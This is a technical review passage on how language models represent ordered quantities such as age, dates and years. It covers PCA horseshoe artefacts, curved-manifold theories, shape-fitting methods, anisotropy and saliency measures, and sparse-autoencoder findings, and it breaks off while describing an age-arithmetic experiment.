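Arcs are common when researchers apply PCA or similar methods to ordered data. Ecologists, archaeologists and psychologists found them long before anyone studied language models, and statisticians call the pattern the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed it using votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They defined the distance between two representatives as roughly the share of 669 roll calls on which they disagreed. They then mapped 401 representatives with multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them approximately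 match a given table. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues imagined people evenly spaced along a line from left to right. If the table held exact distances, scaling would recover the line. They assumed instead that only distances between near neighbours are reliable, and replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d). This leaves small distances almost unchanged but shrinks a distance of 1 to 0.63. People at opposite ends now seem closer together than they are, and no straight line fits the table. They showed that for a person at position x between 0 and 1, the first coordinate is approximately sin(3.67(x − 1/2)) and the second approximately cos(6.39(x − 1/2)), up to a constant. Plotting one against the other gives an arc.

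A straight line relating the first coordinate to true position would still have an R-squared of about 0.97. The sine also reverses direction just before each end, so the most extreme people appear slightly inside the tips of the horseshoe. The same could happen to the youngest and oldest ages in a set of activations.

Activations can form an arc even when the distances between them haven't been compressed. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no feature for every threshold ("older than 1", "older than 2" and so on), each with its own direction at right angles to the rest. The activation for 42 is the sum of 41 directions, and a probe that counts them recovers age perfectly. Across ages, the first principal component follows half a cosine wave and the second follows a whole one, so plotting them against each other gives an arc. The R-squared between age and the first component is again about 0.986.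 But each additional year moves the activation in a new direction, and a straight line accounts for only 60% of the variance in the activations. The voting model in the horseshoe paper has the same structure, with bills as the thresholds.

On a two-dimensional plot, the threshold code looks much like a half circle. But the first two components hold all the variance of a half circle and only 76% of the variance of the threshold code, so reporting the variance in the components that the plot leaves out helps distinguish the two.

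Neuroscientists have found related artefacts in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn from the same year, which showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from data in which nothing oscillates. It is enough for the signals to be smooth, or for copies of one signal to be shifted relative to each other. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifts. If neuron i responds with strength aᵢ to a signal z(t), but with a small shift τᵢ in time, its response is approximately

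aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The shifts add a second component shaped like the slope of the signal, even though there is only one underlying signal. The same would happen with age instead of time if many coordinates of the activation rose and fell in the same way but peaked a few years apart.

PCA only rotates and projects the centroids, so it can't bend a straight line into an arc. If the second component is clearly larger than the noise and varies smoothly with age, the centroids don't lie on a straight line, unless neighbouring ages happen to share the same errors. But an arc is fairly weak evidence for any particular curved shape, because many smooth orderings produce one.

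### Why training might produce curves

Modell and colleagues suggest that curves are useful to the model. Linear operations are a crucial part of how the model turns one layer's output into the next layer's input. If the model encodes age on a straight line, a linear operation can only compute something that rises or falls steadily with age, so it can't pick out people of working age, for instance. If the activation also has a component proportional to age squared, a linear function of the activation can peak at age 40 and fall on both sides. Each further power of age needs another dimension, so a model that makes many functions of age available this way will have a curve that winds through many dimensions.

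Even in the simplest case of their theory, the representation is an arc, because they represent each value of a feature by a vector of length one and a straight line can't lie on the surface of a sphere. One coordinate can still be proportional to age while another changes to keep the length at one, and a linear probe would then decode age perfectly from a curve.

They also prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values depends only on how far apart the values are, then length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values, however much the curve bends. In this case, equal steps in age would cover equal lengths along the curve but not in a straight-line projection.

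In their test on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the years came in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, distances along the curve fitted the new scale with a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after equal spacing had failed, so it needs checking on other models.

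A different explanation starts from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of these embeddings come from a matrix whose entry for words i and j is approximately

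log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their overall frequencies. Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for words on a scale, the entry depends only on the distance between them. June and August, for example, should occur together about as often as March and May, after allowing for how common each month is.

This assumption determines the shape. If the scale wraps around, as months do, the components are pairs of sines and cosines and the first pair traces a circle. If it has two ends, as historical years do, and the matrix entry falls off exponentially with distance, the components alternate between sines and cosines that don't complete a whole number of cycles. With positions x running from −1 to 1, the nth component has amplitude

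aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)),

where σ sets how quickly the association fades with distance and kₙ is the component's frequency. Frequencies rise with n, so amplitudes fall. The slowest waves dominate and form an open arc, while the faster, smaller ones add ripples. The exponential is the same function that produces horseshoes in the voting model, but here it comes from the text itself and not from the analysis.

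The theory also explains how a linear probe can succeed on a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. For a closed loop, R-squared rises from the 0.61 given above for a single circle to 0.76 when a wave that goes round twice is added, and to 0.94 with ten frequencies. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional scale, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components. We should therefore expect a linear probe to score well on a rippled curve.

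Their predictions matched the geometry of embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and of larger text embedding and language models. Even after they deleted all the statistics on how often months occur together, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. Words such as "school" and "pension" could do something similar for age, but the experiments covered only months, historical years and US states. The proofs apply to word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In a language model, the circle of months became cleaner through the layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

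Both accounts could be partly right. The shape should change with the task if usefulness determines it, but stay much the same, at least in early layers, if the statistics of text do.

### One curved feature or several straight ones

A curve in two dimensions might also be two separate features plotted together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Independent parts don't help to predict each other, which is roughly true of latitude and longitude. A feature whose parts are never active together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds, is called a mixture. If no rotation and shift splits the feature in either of these ways,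 it is irreducible.

Real activations never satisfy these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, at whichever rotation makes it smallest:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

A low value means that the feature splits into nearly independent parts. The mixture index looks for a direction v and offset c that put as many points as possible close to zero:

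M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²]).

In the worked example, ε is 0.1, so the mixture index is the largest share of points that can fall within a tenth of the root-mean-square value. A high mixture index suggests a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

They searched for candidates with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied the two measures to pairs of principal components. The groups that stood out included circles for days of the week and months of the year, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They still call such features linear in one sense, since each lies in a small flat subspace, but that subspace has more than one dimension.

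A half circle of ages should count as irreducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. The helix could count as one feature or two, depending on the noise. If the activations are exact, position along the axis determines position on the circle. But noise of about one unit would blur the axis by ten years while leaving the circle readable. The axis would then give roughly the decade and the circle would give the last digit, and these are nearly independent across ages 1 to 99. The result also depends on which ages appear in the text, because both measures average over the data.

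### Fitting several shapes and comparing them

Rather than fit a line and look for problems, a researcher can fit several shapes and see which does best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for this. The researcher describes each candidate shape by the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that it puts between two labels, such as two dates. The method then looks for a linear map W that takes the activations xᵢ into a few dimensions and reproduces those distances. Its loss, summed over all pairs, is

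L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)².

Minimising this directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues place the labels on the ideal shape with ordinary multidimensional scaling, then use ridge regression to predict those positions from the activations. This is in effect a linear probe whose targets are points on a shape, so a good score for the line is the same kind of evidence as a high decoding R-squared.

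They measure the fit by the stress on held-out examples:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

Stress (S) is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the map sends every activation to the same point. The reported score is −log S, so higher is better.

They tried seven shapes, each defined by the distances between labels. If the labels are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ is the gap between two of them, the distance is δ for a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) for a half circle and 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) for a circle. The line and half circle also have versions that use the logarithms of the labels. A "discrete circle" counts steps around a ring, and a cluster shape puts every pair of different labels the same distance apart.

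The main experiments used small instruction-tuned models from three families: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Tiblias and colleagues also tested the base versions of these models and two larger Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and asked a question about time. One example gives the date Anna took a bus (the 16th of January) and dates for two other people, then ends "The first person that took a bus was". There were five such tasks, plus three variants that kept the same facts but asked the model to sort them into categories.

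The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The scores for the best shape and the straight line are averages over 500 random resamples of the data. The shuffled-label scores come from a separate five-fold cross-validation.

| Quantity | Best shape | Best score | Straight line | Best shape, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Circle | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Season of the date | Clusters | 6.85 | 6.31 | 1.00 |
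| Warm or cold month | Tie | 6.31 | 6.31 | 0.38 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| Year of a historical event | Half circle | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Frequency of a habit | Logarithmic line | 3.57 | 1.81 | 0.52 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 6.98 | 6.45 | 0.96 |

The winning shapes were mostly the same across model families and sizes, and they are the ones a person would probably guess. Dates wrap around, historical years don't, and seasons form groups. The shapes tied for warm and cold months because there are only two labels, and almost any shape can fit two points. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the logarithmic results may come from the dataset, since the durations and frequencies in their prompts were already spaced roughly logarithmically, from days to years.

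The best shape's margin was often small. In ordinary cross-validation, it was not statistically distinguishable from the shapes ranked second to fourth in most tasks. With the 500 resamples, the differences were significant in every task except the one with two labels. But resampling the same prompts doesn't add data, and with enough resamples even a tiny consistent difference becomes significant.

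The scores of different shapes are also not directly comparable. If a map put the points on the right shape but in random order, the expected stress would be twice the variance of the shape's distances, divided by their mean square. For evenly spread labels and natural logarithms, this gives a score of 0.97 for a circle, 0.58 for a half circle and 0.41 for a line, roughly in line with the shuffled scores in the table. A circle therefore scores 0.56 higher than a line even when the order is random, which is more than its lead of about 0.4 on dates. The half circle's lead of 0.18 on historical years is about the same as its lead of 0.17 under random order. For time of day, the circle scores 1.21, barely above its shuffled score of 0.99.

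Each shape therefore needs its own shuffled baseline, but most published controls cover only the shape that fit best. A study of age that compared a line, a logarithmic line and a half circle would need all three baselines. Dates may still not lie on a line, especially since Engels and colleagues found circles for months by another method.

Close scores may also occur because more than one shape correctly describes the activations. If activations contain waves of several frequencies, as Karkada and colleagues predict, one linear map can extract a circle from them and another can extract an approximate line. Tiblias and colleagues similarly suggest that models may hold several valid geometries at once and use different ones for different tasks.

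Their results do show that the geometry changes with the question. With the same facts about dates in the prompt, the representations at the final token formed a circle when the question was who came first, and clusters when the question was who did something in a given season. This fits the idea that usefulness shapes the geometry, at least late in the prompt, but the labels also changed, from days of the year to four seasons.

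To test whether the models used these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first-layer activation at the date or time, but only within the few dimensions their method had found. They did this for the three tasks that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered most accurately. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when the noise affected only two dimensions. The same kind of noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in later layers had a weaker effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

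The experiment is good evidence that those few dimensions carry information the model needs to answer. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the representation, since random noise would scramble a line, a circle or a set of clusters alike. Testing the shape would require moving activations along the proposed curve and checking whether the answers change as the curve predicts.

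## Anisotropy and saliency

R-squared alone does not establish the shape of an encoding or whether the model uses it. Measuring anisotropy and saliency can help. Anisotropy is how unequally the activations spread across directions, and saliency is how strongly age shows in the activations or affects the output. No published study appears to score a model's encoding of age on linear fit, anisotropy and saliency together. Bhalla and colleagues may come closest. They plotted the principal components of the activations for age and, for related concepts such as temperature, found that the output changed smoothly as they moved between centroids. Researchers use both "anisotropy" and "saliency" in several senses, so a score for either is hard to interpret without a definition.

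### Average cosine similarity

The best-known definition of anisotropy in language models comes from Kawin Ethayarajh, who in 2019 defined it as the expected cosine similarity between the activations of two randomly chosen words. The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖‖y‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be about 0. In the last layer of GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that it was close to 1, as if all the activations lay in a narrow cone.

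Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this anisotropy to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term separately over 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations have 768 coordinates. In the two most anisotropic layers of each model, three coordinates contributed at least 80% of the average cosine. In XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

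When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. A large coordinate would do little harm if it were constant, because it would raise every cosine by about the same amount. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated the cosines did not dominate the model's predictions.

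These "rogue dimensions" correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. This matters for age because researchers often read the activation at a full stop. With one template and one token per age, punctuation and position are the same in every prompt, so they can't create differences between ages. But if two-digit ages take an extra token, a coordinate that depends on position could separate ages 1 to 9 from the rest and dominate the first principal component.

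### A line and a cloud with the same average cosine

Suppose that each activation for ages 1 to 99 is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a deviation at right angles to it, with a typical length of 3. The dot product of two activations is 100 plus the dot product of their deviations, which averages about zero. Each activation has a squared length of about 100 + 9, so the average cosine is about

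100 / 109 ≈ 0.92.

If the deviations all lie along one direction, in proportion to age minus 50, the ages form a straight, evenly spaced line. If each age's deviation instead has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, the ages form a cloud with no order. The average cosine is about 0.92 in both cases. Subtracting the mean activation lowers it to about 0 in both cases but doesn't change how straight the line is.

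*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) supplements the average cosine of the activations with the "mean-norm ratio", the length of the mean activation divided by their mean length. In the example, this is 10/10.4, or 0.96. When activations have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of this ratio, so the ratio adds little information.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, conclude that the average cosine does not measure isotropy. They define activations as isotropic if they have the same variance in every direction, wherever their mean is. IsoScore, a measure that follows this definition, is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and close to 0 when one direction has nearly all of it. But Rudman and Eickhoff found that IsoScore comes out too low when there are fewer points than dimensions. With 99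 ages and 4,096 dimensions, even the cloud would look highly anisotropic.

### One dominant direction

For the age test, the more useful quantity is how the variance divides among directions within the set of age activations. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the share on the first is

ρ₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) calls this the leading variance ratio. A value of 1 means that all the activations lie on one straight line. Encoding R-squared can't exceed it, because the first principal component is the line that accounts for the most variance. The made-up encodings from the previous section illustrate this:

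| Encoding | Leading variance ratio | Encoding R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One direction per age threshold | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Helix, radius 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic line | 1 | 0.80 |

One dominant direction therefore suggests a line, but the points may be unevenly spaced along it, and the line may have nothing to do with age. In the toy example with formal and chatty sentences, the leading variance ratio of the six separate activations is 0.90, but the first component follows tone. It is therefore better to compute the ratio on centroids.

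In a more realistic case, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small attention model to read numbers from 1 to 1,000 and output the largest so far. The first principal component of its number embeddings explained 70% of the variance, and position along it rose almost steadily with the number. The remaining variance included a curve that the model used to work out which number to output.

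Hindupur and colleagues also analysed what the two parts of the task require. For comparing numbers by a given margin, the most efficient code is a ray from the origin, with number i at aᵢp, where p is a fixed direction and aᵢ grows with i. With only this ray, their model would score each possible answer j by the dot product of aᵢp with an output vector Uⱼ, which is aᵢ(p · Uⱼ). The same j would get the highest score for every i, so the model could only ever output one number. It needs either something besides the ray or a straight line that misses the origin. A language model that has to compare ages and repeat them exactly might also need more than a ray, so a leading variance ratio below 1 isn't necessarily due to noise.

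### What centring, rescaling and whitening change

Besides centring activations, researchers sometimes whiten them, which also means stretching and squeezing the space until every direction has the same variance. In the version that Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) use in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, the whitened activation is

z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − h̄),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of a reference set of activations. The table shows which measures these operations can change, assuming that every regression includes a constant.

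| Measure | Centring | Multiplying all activations by 10 | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Leading variance ratio | Same | Same | Changes |
| First-component R-squared | Same | Same | Changes |
| Encoding R-squared | Same | Same | Changes |
| Decoding R-squared, least squares | Same | Same | Same |
| Decoding R-squared, ridge with fixed λ | Same | Changes | Changes |

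Least squares is unaffected because the weights can undo the transformation. If an invertible matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, then the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same predictions as before:

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah) = w · h.

This also holds for held-out ages if the training data determine a unique solution, but 99 prompts are too few to determine 4,096 weights. Software then usually returns the solution with the smallest weights, which depends on the scale of each direction.

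Ridge regression penalises large weights, so its results depend on the scale of the activations. In the toy example, the squares of the six centred coordinates along the age direction sum to 16. With λ = 16, ridge regression halves the weight on that direction, and R-squared falls from 1 to 0.75. If all the activations were ten times larger, the same λ would shrink the weight by only 1%, and R-squared would be above 0.999. Choosing λ by cross-validation can correct for an overall change of scale, but not for one that affects some directions more than others.

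PCA also depends on relative scale. If a researcher shrinks the tone direction tenfold without changing the model, tone's variance falls from 25 to 0.25. Age then becomes the first component, so first-component R-squared rises from 0 to 1 and encoding R-squared from 0.10 to 0.91.

Whitening should never use the covariance of the age activations being tested. If 99 centred activations span 98 dimensions, giving each dimension the same variance makes all 99 points equally far apart. The activation for 42 is then as far from the one for 43 as from the one for 80, and encoding R-squared is exactly 1/98, the average score for shuffled ages. Ono and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the covariance from 100,000 samples of general text. Whitening this way keeps a perfect line perfect, because a linear map keeps equal steps equal, but it can raise or lower the R-squared of an imperfect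 one.

Ordinary distance between whitened activations is called Mahalanobis distance. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) compared it with ordinary distance between unwhitened activations for about 2,000 personas, measuring how often each distance correctly identified which of two personas behaved more like a third. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary distance was right 62.1% of the time and Mahalanobis distance 64.3%. A distance that also followed the curve of the data was right 68.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues use "anisotropy" in yet another sense, to mean that the spread around each point differs by direction.

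### Comparisons between models

Anisotropy can make cosine comparisons between models unreliable. Ono and colleagues studied a bias test that checks whether one group of names or words is closer to pleasant words than another group. One version compares young people's names with old people's. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was 0.997, which left very little room for real differences. Across seven models and ten tests, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of cases, strengthening some associations and weakening others.

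In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared how twelve small models arrange 21 emotions. For each model, Jeong made a table of the cosine distances between emotions, then correlated the tables. The base and chat versions of five model families mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between families. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose anisotropy was 0.997, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Rescaling its table could not help, because multiplying the distances by a constant or shifting them does not change the correlation. Jeong considers such comparisons unreliable above an anisotropy of 0.95 and recommends reporting anisotropy alongside them. The threshold is based largely on one model, which was also the smallest and had numerical problems in its later layers, so anisotropy may not fully explain the low correlations.

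Dropping components can also distort comparisons between models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined measures of how much 21 models share between languages, including one that first reduced the activations with PCA. In the models that scored highest on that measure, PCA kept only two components at the layer where the score peaked, even when the activations had 5,120 dimensions. The discarded components still encoded the language of the text. An age test that keeps only the top few components could similarly find age in one model and miss it in another that encodes it equally well. Held-out decoding R-squared on the full activations is a safer basis for comparison.

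Rudman and Eickhoff found that making activations less isotropic tended to improve performance in experiments with three models and nine tasks, so high anisotropy isn't necessarily a defect. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, suggest that training itself strengthens a few directions. They extracted the main directions from activations at several stages of training and found that model updates were more concentrated in those directions than in control directions.

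### Saliency as a share of variance

"Saliency" has no standard definition in this area either. *Towards prediction of morphological heart age from computed tomography angiography* (2025), which predicts people's ages from heart scans, uses the term for the regression weight of each part of the image. The counterpart in a language model would be a probe's 4,096 weights, which describe the probe but may provide little information about the model.

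For the age line, one useful meaning is the share of the variance in the activations that is due to age. If c is the centroid for each age, then

share = (average of ‖c − h̄‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

*ICON decomposition* (2026) defines a similar share for image models by setting one variable to each of its values and averaging over the others. A researcher can do the same for age by putting every age into every template. If age moves the activation further in formal sentences than in chatty ones, the extra variation is an interaction and is not included in either variable's share under this definition.

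In the toy example, the share is 2.7/27.7, or about 0.10. This equals encoding R-squared because the centroids lie on an evenly spaced line. In general, when every age has the same number of prompts,

encoding R-squared = share × encoding R-squared of the centroids.

Suppose the centroids form a half circle and wording adds as much variance as age does. Age's share of the variance is then 0.5, and encoding R-squared is 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.42. A low encoding R-squared can come from a curved encoding, a small share or both, and reporting the two factors separately shows which. The share also depends heavily on the prompts: with a single template it is 1 by definition, however little the activations differ, but in ordinary text it would probably be tiny.

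### Saliency as an effect on the output

The other useful meaning is the sensitivity of the output to movement along the age direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation, so that Jv is the change in each token's score for one unit of movement along v. Let p be the model's current probabilities for the next token. Shafran and Geva define the capacity of v as

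σₚ(Jv),

the standard deviation of the score changes, weighted by p. If every score rises by the same amount, the capacity is 0, and indeed softmax would give the same probabilities as before.

For example, suppose the next word is "retired" with probability 0.2 or "working" with probability 0.8. Moving one unit along the age direction, which is ten years in the toy example, raises the score of "retired" by 0.5 and doesn't change the score of "working". Weighted by probability, the mean change is 0.1 and the mean squared change is 0.05, so the capacity is √(0.05 − 0.01), or 0.2.

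Shafran and Geva calculate the effect on one word by multiplying capacity by responsiveness and alignment. Responsiveness is the standard deviation of an indicator that equals 1 for the word of interest and 0 for all others, here √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Alignment is the correlation between that indicator and the score changes, here 1. The product is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08, so ten extra years should raise the probability of "retired" from 0.20 to about 0.28. The exact value is 0.29; the estimate differs because the formula uses only the slope at the starting point.

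Shafran and Geva applied the formula to 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with context. An age direction might therefore matter a lot after "She is entitled to" and hardly at all after "She lives at number". When capacity was low, moving along a concept's direction had 84% less effect.

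They also compared ways of choosing the direction and found that directions from the difference between two averages had 90% more capacity than random directions, while those from linear probes had only 38% more. For age, the counterpart of a difference between averages is u, the average change in the activation per year, so u is probably a better choice than the probe's weights w. Using u at its full length gives the sensitivity per year of age. A researcher who measures this at the full stop in "They are 42 years old." should also add up the effects on later tokens, as Shafran and Geva did, since age may not affect the very next one. A single sensitivity value may not describe the whole line, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight-line distances between age activations correlated only weakly (0.36) with differences in the model's output.

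The variance along a direction often doesn't match that direction's effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews an experiment that isolated the part of each concept vector in directions to which the output is sensitive. That part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance but affected the task more than the rest of the vector did. In other cases, variance and effect are related. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), feed-forward layers shrank high-variance directions less than low-variance ones. In the middle layers, concept directions behaved almost exactly like other directions with similar variance, which suggests that variance mattered more than the concept did.

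The fit can be perfect even when age has negligible saliency in both senses. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals age divided by 1,000, the rest depend only on wording and have a total variance of 25, and no later layer uses the age coordinate. Least squares gives that coordinate a weight of 1,000 and achieves an R-squared of 1. Yet age accounts for about 0.003% of the variance, and moving the activation along the age direction doesn't change the output. Ridge regression on 99 prompts with λ = 1 would achieve an R-squared of only 0.14, so its penalty gives some protection against encodings with very little variance, but not against high-variance encodings that no later layer uses.

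The probe may also find a different direction from the one the model uses. In the small model that Hindupur and colleagues trained, a ridge probe decoded the numbers with an R-squared of 0.981, but the cosine between its direction and the one the model used to compare numbers was only 0.216, an angle of about 78 degrees. Decoding weights normally differ somewhat from an encoding direction, but a researcher who measures sensitivity along the probe's weights could badly misjudge how much the model relies on the encoding.

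### Reading the three measures together

A researcher can compute all three measures on the same prompts: decoding R-squared on held-out ages, the leading variance ratio on the centroids, and the sensitivity of the output along u compared with random directions of the same length. There are no agreed thresholds for "high" and "low". A half circle scores 0.99 and 0.84 on the first two measures, which would probably count as high, so the researcher still needs to check separately whether the line is straight.

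| Linear fit | Leading variance ratio | Sensitivity of output | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A nearly straight age line, in a direction that affects the output |
| High | High | Low | A nearly straight age line with little effect in these contexts, though it may matter in others |
| High | Low | High | Age is linearly readable and its direction affects the output, but the centroids also vary in other ways, as on a helix |
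| High | Low | Low | A probe can read age, but the model may not use that direction |
| Low | High | High | One direction dominates and affects the output, but it is not proportional to age; it may follow the logarithm of age or the number of tokens |
| Low | High | Low | One direction dominates, perhaps because of a single odd prompt, with little sign that it matters |
| Low | Low | High | No age line; u may overlap with some other feature that affects the output |
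| Low | Low | Low | No sign of a linear encoding, though age could still lie on a closed loop or in some other nonlinear form |

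## What experiments on age have found

Two spring 2026 studies from the interpretability company Goodfire directly examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents age. Neither reports an R-squared for a straight-line fit to age. Bhalla and colleagues list the shape as a "line", but Wurgaft and colleagues found a curve so bent that the straight-line distance between two ages is a poor guide to the years between them. Other researchers have looked for the age of a chatbot's user, or of the person who wrote a social media post, which are different quantities.

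### Ages stated in a sentence

Bhalla and colleagues, whose 99 age prompts were the earlier worked example, collected activations for nine concepts, always at layer 19 and at the last token of the text. A table in their appendix classifies age, temperature, formality and sentence length as lines, days of the week as a circle, calendar years as a helix, and colours as a paraboloid (a bowl-shaped surface). They don't report a measurement of how straight the lines are, and their main text describes the shapes in their PCA plots as "curved, often nonlinear geometries".

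They also tested whether these activations affect the output. For age, they ended the prompt with "They are" and tracked the probabilities of "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly" as the next word. They kept enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance, split the ages into five to ten equal bins, and averaged the activations in each bin. They then took a prompt about an age near the middle of the range and moved its activation from one average to the next in short straight steps. They report that outputs changed smoothly and predictably along such paths, but their examples are colours and temperature, and they give no separate measurement for age.

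A path through the averages follows whatever shape they form, so it should work about as well on an arc as on a straight line. The four words are also coarse, and a model that knew only the decade could shift smoothly from "young" to "elderly". The method does depend on the shape in one way, because it adds each average's difference from the overall mean to the activation of the middling prompt. On a straight line, a middling age sits at the mean, so the result lands on the line. On an arc, the mean lies inside the bend, so the steered activations would all miss the arc by the same offset.

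### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

Most of that paper is about sparse autoencoders, the networks that Engels and colleagues used to search for multidimensional features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation h as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on from its dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The weights z can't be negative, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps nearly all of them at zero. A feature is a direction together with its weight. Researchers initially hoped each feature would stand for one concept and its weight would give the concept's strength, much as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 or 65,536 directions on 500 million tokens of general text. Most of the autoencoders used between 64 and 256 features at a time.

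If ages lay on a straight line, a single feature could cover them all, with a weight that grew by the same amount each year. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways features can cover a curve. In compact capture, a few features act as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers only its own stretch, so one might cover small children and another people in their eighties. Dilution lies between these, with many features covering overlapping stretches and several active at any one age.

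Llama's activations showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues picked the most useful features for each concept one at a time and measured how much of the variance they could rebuild. Averaged across concepts, this share kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For calendar years, they describe some features that respond to the final digit, and so activate once every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. For temperature, Goodfire gives the example of a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Age may divide similarly, but neither source describes individual features for it.

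Anyone searching an existing autoencoder for age could therefore mistake a feature that is active from 70 to 90 for a category, "elderly people", when it is one piece of a continuous curve. But finding several such features isn't good evidence that the curve bends. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with more features than a shape needs may assign different ones to different regions, and in principle this applies to a straight segment too.

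Grouping the features that together encode a concept is also difficult. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features for colours, days and temperature. Grouping by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to recover the groups. Measures of which features tend to be active together worked best. The known concepts they report recovering without labels are temperature, colours and political bias, so it is unclear whether the method would find age.

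### Ages the model has to work out

Wurgaft and colleagues used ages that the model had to work out by addition, rather than ages stated in the prompt. In a typical prompt, Alice is 35, Bob is 7 years older, and the question of Bob's age is followed by the unfinished answer "Bob is". Alice's age ran from 1 to 99 and the gap from 1 to 10 years. They kept the 909 prompts with answers from 10 to 100, which gives nine prompts with the answer 10 and ten for every other answer. They read the activation at the last token, just before the model produces Bob's age, at layer 28 of 32, a late layer chosen so that the model would have finished working out the answer.

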